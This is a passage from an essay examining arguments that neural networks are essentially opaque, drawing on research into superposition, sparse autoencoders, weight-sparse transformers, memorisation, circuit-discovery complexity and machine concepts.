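With five features and two dimensions, the network can arrange the directions as a regular pentagon. Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, with each direction 72 degrees from the next and one unit long. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.309, and non-neighbouring ones have a cosine of −0.809. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the interference that one active feature causes in its neighbours. The network's readings are then:

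| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one feature is active, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, and the other four outputs are 0. The active feature's output is slightly too low, but the network can correct it by making the directions a little longer. If two neighbouring features are active, their outputs are exactly right. But if features 1 and 3 are active, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is negative, so both outputs are 0. Feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them, gets 0.309 from each, so its output is still 0.309 after the bias. The network therefore misses both active features and reports an inactive one.

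This arrangement works only if features are rarely active together. If each of five features is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active in about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that figure is 81%. When five features of different importance were always active, the trained network gave each of the two most important its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

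Elhage and colleagues found that networks can also compute with features in superposition. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron served one feature when the features were common and many when they were very rare. The researchers therefore suggest that real networks are noisily simulating much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron. Their evidence for this is indirect. Superposition would explain why polysemantic neurons are common, but in a real network, unlike in a toy model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

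### An argument for essential opacity

Superposition suggests a simple argument that people can never understand the most capable networks:

1. Capable networks need superposition, because the world contains far more useful features than any practical network has neurons.
2. Superposition removes any unit that people could read, since neither a neuron nor a weight has a meaning of its own.
3. People can't understand a network without readable units.
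4. So people can't understand capable networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) supports parts of this argument. Language models know about people who come up less than once in a million words, and features this rare can be packed together with the least interference. The paper also argues that understanding a network depends on dividing it into parts, because this lets people reason about it "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". But it doesn't accept the conclusion, and suggests building networks without superposition, finding the hidden directions after training, or combining the two.

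Understanding probably does require readable units if "unit" is defined broadly, but then the requirement is easier to meet than the argument needs it to be. A unit doesn't have to be a neuron or even a direction in activation space. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides up the weights instead. In the toy model, each mechanism is a copy of the weight matrix with all but one column set to zero. Martin Keane's description of the 432-weight network also didn't depend on giving each neuron a separate role. It describes the state of all sixteen neurons moving along a spiral.

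### Hidden or lost?

Features in superposition can sometimes be recovered, though the argument also assumes that they can't. In the pentagon, each activation is hard to interpret by itself, since the first one, for example, rises with features 1, 2 and 5 and falls with features 3 and 4. But anyone who knows the five directions, and knows that only one feature is active, can tell from the two together which one it is. Mathematicians call this kind of recovery compressed sensing. It can often rebuild a long list of numbers from a short one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

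Recovery can fail if several features are active. Features 1 and 3 at full strength produce activations of (0.191, 0.588), the same as feature 2 at a strength of 0.618. No method could determine from those two numbers which case had occurred. But the later parts of the network receive the same two numbers, so they can't respond differently to the two cases either. An interpreter who knew the directions could predict that the network would confuse them. Some information about the input is lost, but none that is needed to explain what the network does next.

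The geometry allows the number of directions an interpreter would have to find to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If it did, a full list might be impossible even to store. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that, at least for certain logical tasks, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features, far fewer than the geometry would let them represent.

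Their proof is a counting argument. Suppose a layer has to rearrange a million yes-or-no features into some given order. The weights have to encode which of the million factorial possible orders is the right one, which takes at least about 18 million bits, or 2.3 million 8-bit weights. A square grid of that many weights connects about 1,500 neurons to 1,500 others. Superposition might therefore allow roughly 1,500 neurons to do the work of a million, but 50 would be too few.

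A construction comes close to the proven limit. The network's task is to report, for each of a long list of feature pairs, whether both features are active. The construction gives each pair its own random set of neurons, and both features in the pair add 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 then leaves 1 if both are active and 0 if only one is. Different sets share some neurons, which causes noise, so the next step averages over each set and discards small values. For *m′* pairs, this needs about √*m′* neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found the same technique in toy networks that learned it by gradient descent.

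These results are about logical operations on inputs with very few active features, and the resources the construction needs grow exponentially with the number of active features. They may not carry over exactly to language models, but they suggest that the number of features a network computes is roughly in line with its number of weights. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, that could mean billions of features. Reading a billion labels at one per second would take about 32 years. The list of features is finite even with superposition, but its length still poses the problem of size that Søgaard identified.

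### Looking for the directions

The main tool for finding directions in a trained network is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes the activations *h* of one layer, turns them into a much longer list *z*, and uses *z* to rebuild *h*:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ is a ReLU or something similar that sets most of the entries in *z* to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the matching entry of *z* says how strongly that direction is present. The columns together are called the dictionary. Training minimises

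‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first part is the error in rebuilding *h*, and the second adds up the entries of *z*, so a higher λ encourages the autoencoder to use fewer directions at a time. Some versions, such as TopK, instead keep only the largest few entries of *z* and set the others to zero.

For the pentagon, an ideal autoencoder would have five entries in *z* and the five pentagon directions in its dictionary. In a real network, nobody knows how many entries there should be. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 entries per activation, which gave a dictionary of 73,728 directions for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Training on 500 million tokens of text took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

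The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so a person or another language model reads the passages that most strongly activate an entry, writes a description, and tests whether the description predicts where the entry will be active in new text. In small models, researchers have found entries for DNA sequences and for legal language. In 2024, according to Adler and Shavit, Anthropic researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages.

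These results are evidence that some features can be read despite superposition, since people found units with a recognisable meaning in a model whose neurons mostly lacked one. But the catalogue was far from complete, and the Anthropic researchers thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". The autoencoders also leave out part of the activations they describe. The trained ones in the *Sanity Checks* study accounted for about 85% of the variation, and the other 15% may be important.

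### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If a network has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Among nine autoencoders trained on a much smaller model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so each run misses some meaningful features.

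They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses. But the amount of agreement depends on the method. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training and an older type of autoencoder.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the mismatches by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is much higher than 30%, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different model, and they only required a feature to match in the decoder. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were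 active less often. Many of the unstable features responded only to surface details, such as fragments of words.

The unstable features also weren't random. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, just as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles and still show the same streets. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the same thing can be described well in several ways, so the disagreement doesn't show that there is nothing to find.

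Training on more text makes autoencoders' features agree more, but perhaps not enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The paper also proves that the features will eventually agree under certain conditions, including that a single set of features is best. If several sets are equally good, no amount of text will make the runs agree. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for the smaller model, and two of those runs still shared only 42% of their features.

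One reason autoencoders find several equally good answers might be that some features aren't single directions. Days of the week form a cycle, for example, so a network might arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder would have to split the circle into separate directions, and two runs could split it in different places. Gerasimov's group cites an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that this is what to expect for concepts with more than one dimension. In that case, the circle would be the readable unit, and the differences between runs would be a fault in the method rather than evidence of essential opacity, because an autoencoder would be the wrong tool for finding the circle.

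### Do they find anything at all?

A more serious doubt is whether the usual tests can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Korznikov's group trained autoencoders while holding some of their parts at, or close to, random values. They scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
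| Single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a feature changes only the intended fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result undermines the use of high scores as proof that an autoencoder has found a model's real features, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningless. In one of the partly random versions, each direction could move as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could therefore turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The versions with completely fixed directions are a cleaner test of what an autoencoder can do without learning its directions.

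The study also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation was a sum of a few features, drawn from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the more realistic case, where some features were much rarer than others, every type of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK type recovered 43%. The dictionary might therefore lack the feature behind a rare but dangerous behaviour.

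In the easier case, where all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types explained about two-thirds of the variation in the same data but recovered almost none of the features. They failed because of their design, since the data contained features that could be recovered. This is strong evidence that superposition can be reversed without knowing the features in advance, at least when they are single directions of equal frequency.

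None of this proves that someone will find the units in a large language model. Nobody has the true list of features for a real model, and those features might not be neat directions like those in the artificial test. But better methods could fix most of the failures so far, and an argument for essential opacity has to include a reason why they couldn't.

### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

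Researchers could also avoid the problem by training networks with little superposition from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) tested this on small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, the program set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has very few connections, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

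The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or subset of the network's parts, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the quoted text should end. Removing everything else from the network left its performance on the task almost unchanged, while removing the circuit's parts severely impaired it.

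Researchers used their explanation of a second circuit to predict a new kind of failure. The circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network use too few brackets. The network did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram. Each of these circuits took roughly a day of a researcher's work.

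People can interpret many individual weights in weight-sparse transformers, which superposition was expected to prevent. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models.

But Gao's group estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. At that rate, a sparse version of a model that costs $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Some superposition also remained in the harder tasks, where concepts were still spread over several neurons that had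 other functions too. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may always be useful.

Capable networks probably do need superposition, in the sense that building them without it would be too expensive. That depends on the price of computation and the design of the network. Elhage's group suggested that the expense might be reduced by a mixture of experts, a design in which only the relevant blocks of neurons run for each input. Extra neurons would then add little computation, so there would be less reason for features to share them. If expense is the only obstacle to avoiding superposition, the resulting opacity is relative, even if the obstacle lasts for decades.

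A defender of essential opacity could reply that this doesn't matter, because the networks people actually use are dense. The defender would then have to claim only that these networks use superposition, not that they need it. This is a fair reply, but the argument then depends on people being unable to recover readable units from a dense network, and the evidence on that point is much less favourable to the defender.

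Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse networks to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other kind of mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and both tests used tiny four-layer models.

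They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Better tools for undoing superposition wouldn't solve this problem, because someone could know what every feature meant and still have no explanation shorter than the network itself.

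## Whether a network has any short description

There are three main reasons to doubt that people could ever find a short explanation of a large network. Networks store huge numbers of facts that have nothing in common, some processes have no shortcut that would let anyone skip the steps, and finding a small explanation inside a network may take too much computation.

### How much a network can memorise

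A string of digits is compressible if a shorter program can print it. The first million digits of pi are compressible, but most strings are not. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* zeros and ones, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than 1 string in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a language model can store. They trained models on strings of randomly chosen tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only from memory. If a trained model gives a string of 100 random bits a probability of 1 in 1,024, anyone with the model can specify the string in about 10 bits, so the model holds the other 90. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits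 instead of 16 only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83.

The estimated capacity per weight depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier studies, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits in a test with random labels. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 180 gigabytes, or roughly 180,000 long novels. This is an extrapolation, since the models whose capacities Morris and colleagues list have at most about 7 million weights.

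The argument for opacity is that no summary can shorten whatever part of this capacity holds unrelated facts, and that nobody could read it all, since that would take about 500 years at a novel's worth a day.

When Morris and colleagues trained language models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they learned general patterns. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens has room for only about 0.002 bits per token, so it can memorise only a small part of its training text. But the researchers' measure of memorisation excludes anything that a larger reference model, trained on much more text, has also learned, which probably includes facts such as a famous athlete's sport. A model could therefore score low on memorisation and still store millions of unrelated facts, so the claim that large models store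 a lot of incompressible information is probably true.

### An attempt to reverse-engineer a lookup

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight language model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes (*Fact Finding*, 2023). They isolated five layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that turn an athlete's name into a sport, but they couldn't explain how the neurons do it.

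The team explains this failure by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A microfeature picks out a single example or a few very similar ones, such as being Michael Jordan. A macrofeature covers many examples, such as having the first name George. No macrofeature helps with a pure memorisation task. As Google DeepMind puts it, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help much with Donovan Mitchell's team. A network that does such a task doesn't need intermediate activations with a general meaning, so a neuron can only be described by how strongly it responds to each name.

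Two neurons with invented numbers illustrate this. A positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball:

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | −1 | 2 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | −2 | −1 | baseball |
| Michael Jordan | −1 | 2 | 1 | basketball |
| George Brett | −2 | 1 | −1 | baseball |

Each neuron alone would get two of the four athletes wrong. Neuron 1 gives Aaron Judge a 1 only because that makes the totals correct. The team concluded that the only complete explanation of a pure lookup is the list of inputs and outputs.

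### The telephone book

A telephone book is also incompressible, because a person's name reveals nothing about their number, but people don't find it opaque. One rule, "find the name and read the number beside it", explains every answer, and anyone can say what would happen if an entry changed. The length of the book doesn't matter because answering a question takes only one line. Incompressible contents are therefore not enough to make something opaque.

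A network spreads each fact over many neurons that also serve other facts, as superposition allows, instead of storing facts in separate entries like a telephone book. But anyone with the list of names can run the network on each one and record the answers. If the 1,500 athletes played three equally common sports, the list of answers would take 1,500 × log₂3 ≈ 2,400 bits, or about 300 bytes. That is a very short description of what 50,000 neurons do with those names. It doesn't explain how the neurons produce the answers, but if the task is a pure lookup, there may be little more to learn from them.

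The comparison works less well for knowledge that isn't a list of separate entries. Many tasks are what Google DeepMind calls "memorisation with rules of thumb". For example, most English nouns add an "s" in the plural, but "child" doesn't. A rule and a list of exceptions are still easy to understand. But a language model's answer to a legal question might depend on thousands of stored details that modify one another, whereas someone looking up a number never has to combine thousands of lines of the book.

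### A paragraph for a terabyte

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, applies the argument about length to whole models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if such an explanation were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

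An explanation that lets someone predict everything a network does can't be much shorter than the shortest program with the same outputs, because a programmer could turn the explanation into such a program. But people rarely need to predict everything at once. Engineers understand airliners, whose drawings wouldn't fit into a paragraph, because they divide the work and look up the part they need. The argument that a network with no short description must be opaque is weak because it assumes the whole explanation has to fit in one person's short-term memory.

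Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument is that a simplified account tends to drop the unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. A telephone book with one missing line is nearly perfect, but it doesn't help the person who needs that line. A safety inspector may be in this position, so a good summary of a model can't replace a search for its exceptions. People might still be able to understand an exception once they found it.

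A short description isn't enough for transparency either. Someone could train a network with a billion weights on puzzles that a small program generates at random. The training program, the puzzle generator and the random seed would fit in a few kilobytes and would reproduce every weight on the same hardware. They would describe the network completely but wouldn't show how it solves the puzzles.

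### Processes with no shortcut

Some calculations have shortcuts. To add the numbers from 1 to 1,000, a person can multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the quickest way to learn its result is to carry out the steps.

One of Wolfram's examples is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes by a fixed rule. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without an obvious pattern. Wolfram suspected that nobody could find its value after a million steps much faster than by running them.

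Irreducible processes are a natural candidate for essential opacity. Humphreys conceded that an exact solution would remove a simulation's opacity, and these processes have none. In his 2004 book he wrote that where opacity is ineliminable, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve models by trial and error. Creel calls abandoning it premature and unnecessary, because people can often have one form of transparency when they can't have every form. Wolfram's cellular automata are an example, since anyone who has read the rule knows the algorithm completely, even though they can't predict the millionth row.

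### A network that computes a hash

The same thing can happen in a neural network. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a number of fixed length. Changing one letter changes the number unpredictably, and recovering the text from the number is impractical.

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and challenged readers to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input, including "vegetable dog". Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student named Alex solved the puzzle. He saw at once that the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had designed the network by hand.

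He worked out the end of the network first. The last two layers compare 16 whole numbers with 16 stored ones. For each number *v* and stored number *x*, they calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If *v* equals *x*, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If *v* is one higher, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other whole number. The last neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

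The rest was much harder. Alex merged redundant neurons, reducing about 2 million to 75,000, then gave the problem to a program that solves sets of constraints, which never finished. He tried again with a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then got stuck. Finally, he noticed that the layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times and guessed that the network was a hash function. He compared its activations with the results of several common hash functions and found that it computed MD5.

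Alex then matched neurons to the variables of MD5 and found a bug the designers hadn't known about. The network calculates the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He still couldn't work backwards from the stored number to the input. He found the answer by trying pairs of English words, after an earlier attempt with the 10,000 most popular words had failed.

This network counts against inferring that a network is opaque because it has no shortcut. Alex knew which algorithm the network carried out, could say when it would go wrong, and could have disabled it by removing its final comparison. He could find the hash of a new phrase only by calculating it, which limited what he could predict but didn't stop him from understanding the algorithm.

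An inspector who knew an AI system's whole algorithm could still lack important knowledge about it. If the system behaved badly only when its input had a certain hash, the inspector could be unable to name the dangerous input. But the inspector would know that the check existed and could remove it.

The puzzle is much weaker evidence that people can interpret trained networks. People designed this network to be solvable and left hints, and its function was in cryptography textbooks, so Alex had to recognise MD5 rather than discover it. The puzzle does show that a network's outputs can be unpredictable even when we fully know its algorithm.

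### Laws of large systems

Another reason for pessimism, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that large networks are complex systems, with many weak non-linear connections between huge numbers of parts. They argue that researchers should not expect to explain AI models from their smallest components, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule and psychologists don't explain people's behaviour neuron by neuron. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour when engineers remove entire layers, so researchers learn little from individual parts.

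This argument is against one research method and doesn't imply that networks are opaque at every level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They therefore expect useful descriptions at a higher level. Representation engineering is also closer to the method they criticize than they suggest, because the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds are patterns across many neurons too.

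Some other complex systems have short descriptions, which is a reason for optimism about networks. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could follow them all, but halving its volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure. The law is simple because the differences between molecules average out.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, predict laws of this kind for neural networks. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe training with a few aggregate quantities, as physics describes a gas. They cite simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, theories of what happens as networks become infinitely wide, and simple empirical laws for quantities such as performance on new data. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

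Simon and colleagues' title is a prediction, and they concede that people still train networks using methods found largely by trial and error. But even if they are right, the theory might not answer the questions that make people call networks opaque. The gas law doesn't give the position of any molecule, and a law that predicts a model's average error wouldn't explain why the model gave one patient the wrong diagnosis. Simon and colleagues say that their theory shouldn't try to describe everything, and compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own project to physics. Laws of large systems show that a short description can exist for some questions even if the parts are very complicated. It is still uncertain whether one exists for questions about a network's particular answers.

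### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it might take too long. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, claim that finding circuits would involve an "intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness" even if researchers overcame every other obstacle. They studied abstract networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of most language models.

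One problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that, with every other neuron off, gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but there can be too many candidates to check, since even 100 neurons contain about 17 trillion sets of ten. The problem has been proved NP-complete, so a fast method that always worked could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems in scheduling, packing and logic. Decades of research have found no such method, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

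Proofs like these build a network that contains a known hard problem. One such problem is finding the smallest number of guards who can watch all the corridors of a large museum, if a guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads to it. The network has one neuron for each room, which always outputs 1, and one for each corridor, which outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are the outputs of the neurons for the rooms at its ends. A corridor neuron is on only if both its room neurons are on. The network answers "yes" if any corridor neuron is on.

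To change the answer to "no", someone has to switch off every corridor neuron. The smallest set of hidden neurons whose removal does this is the same size as the smallest team of guards. For four rooms in a line, both sizes are 2, because guards in the two middle rooms can see all three corridors. A fast way to find the smallest set of neurons in every network would therefore also be a fast way to find the smallest team of guards for any museum.

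Finding small circuits is hard even in shallow networks, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder than finding one that matches it on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits sometimes look accurate on test data but fail on other inputs.

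One easier problem they identify is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output for an input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks it. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, then switching neurons off one at a time, in any order, must break the output at some step. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a step, which takes about ten runs for 1,024 neurons. The circuit may include many useless neurons but is still a useful starting point.

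### Worst cases and trained networks

These proofs show that no fast method works for every network, including networks built to contain a difficult puzzle. They don't settle whether trained networks are among the hard cases. SAT solvers face the same theoretical barrier and still solve many large practical problems, although Alex's solver got stuck on the hash function, which was designed to be hard to reverse.

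Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which existing methods disagreed with one another or found circuits that didn't match the model. These results could also mean that the methods were poor. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) reported that the neurons in one part of language models give descriptions as sparse as those of sparse autoencoders, and used these neurons to trace circuits. This is encouraging, but doesn't show that the circuits are close to the smallest possible.

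A more basic problem is that finding the smallest circuit does not by itself explain a network. A laptop could find the smallest working circuit in ARC's 432-weight network within minutes by testing all 65,536 subsets of its 16 neurons on a thousand inputs, but the network remains unexplained. Keane found that disabling almost any part of it badly damages its accuracy, so the smallest accurate circuit is probably most of the network. Conversely, people can understand a circuit that contains a few unnecessary neurons.

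Computational hardness limits machines as well as people, so if it made a network opaque, the network would be opaque to any investigator with limited time. Showing that trained networks are opaque for this reason would require evidence that they are hard cases.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, reverse engineering is undecidable, meaning that no program could do it in every case, even with unlimited time. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. But a single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, and if its inputs have limited length and precision, there are finitely many of them. The task is then decidable, although testing every input could take longer than the age of the universe.

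Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some networks have properties that no efficient algorithm can find, even with access to every weight. However, these networks were deliberately built to hide something.

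## Concepts that humans lack

A large network may not divide the world into the categories that people use, and it would be hard to explain even if it did. If its internal categories match no human concept, someone could find every feature and trace every circuit and still be unable to say what any of them meant. Burrell's concern about the mismatch between machine computation and human reasoning is partly about this problem.

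### Representational opacity

Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, named this problem representational opacity. Humphreys had previously worried about calculations too long to follow, but this kind of opacity concerns what a machine's internal representations stand for. Alvarado and Humphreys write that opaque representations "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" (quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*). They ask whether some of these are "permanently unknowable" and leave the question open.

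According to Ratti, Humphreys thought that a network's representations are hard to read for two reasons. They are distributed over many neurons, as in superposition, which researchers can sometimes undo. They are also implicit, so someone has to work out what they refer to, often without a known method. The new worry is that a feature might mean nothing to anyone even after researchers have isolated it.

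Psychiatrists, for example, can help engineers choose which features of a brain scan a program should use, such as the thickness of the cortex. If a network constructs its own features instead, they may be quantities that psychiatrists have never considered.

Ratti replies that this matters only for some purposes. In cancer research, a complex model may be useless for explaining how a tumour develops, but biologists can still use it to sort tumours into molecular types and check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. This is a good reason to use such models, but it doesn't make them less opaque, since biologists can trust the sorting without knowing which features of the tumours it depends on.

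### Missing words, missing concepts and unlearnable concepts

"Humans have no concept for this" can mean three quite different things:

- **A missing word.** People would recognise the category but have no name for it. They knew the smell of rain on dry ground long before two scientists coined the word "petrichor" in 1964.
- **A missing concept.** Nobody has the concept yet, but people could acquire it, as they once acquired the concepts of negative numbers and entropy.
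- **An unlearnable concept.** No human could acquire the concept, however good the teaching.

Only an unlearnable concept would make a network essentially opaque. A feature that matches no familiar linguistic concept could belong to any of the three groups.

Anyone with a copy of a network can sort pictures by whether they activate a certain feature, without any idea what the pictures have in common. Acquiring the concept must therefore mean more than being able to sort pictures this way. A better test is whether the person can predict how the feature will respond to a new picture.

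There are probably concepts that humans can't learn. No amount of training would teach a dog what a prime number is, and it would be surprising if humans were the only animal without such limits. But people can get around many of their limits with writing, diagrams and mathematics, and the comparison with dogs doesn't show that any existing network uses concepts that humans can't learn. If a category were unlearnable only because its definition had ten thousand clauses, the problem would again be size, not a separate source of opacity.

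### Fazi's argument from incommensurability

In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher Beatrice Fazi (2020) offers a reason to think that machine categories are out of human reach. Her example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like an upright oval, but the network detects complicated patterns of darker and lighter pixels. Fazi holds that people "would have not (and could have not)" come up with its representations.

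She calls human and machine abstraction incommensurable, meaning that they have no common standard of comparison. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had used the word for successive scientific theories. She argues that two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and that people and computers have none. Anyone who opens the black box might therefore find "nothing to translate".

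The requirement of common experience seems too strong. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can photograph the ultraviolet markings on flowers and explain what bees are responding to. People and networks also seem to have something in common. The network in Fazi's example learned from zeros that people wrote. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games, still played by the same rules and on the same board as people do.

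Even if machine abstractions are incommensurable with human ones, people might still be able to learn them. Fazi notes that Kuhn distinguished translation from interpretation. A term may have no equivalent in another theory's language, but people can still make it intelligible. Modern chemistry has no equivalent term for phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to release, yet historians can explain what chemists meant by it. On Kuhn's understanding, incommensurability means that a word or concept is missing. Fazi wants a more radical version, but she alternates between saying that people can't represent these abstractions "at present" and suggesting that they never could.

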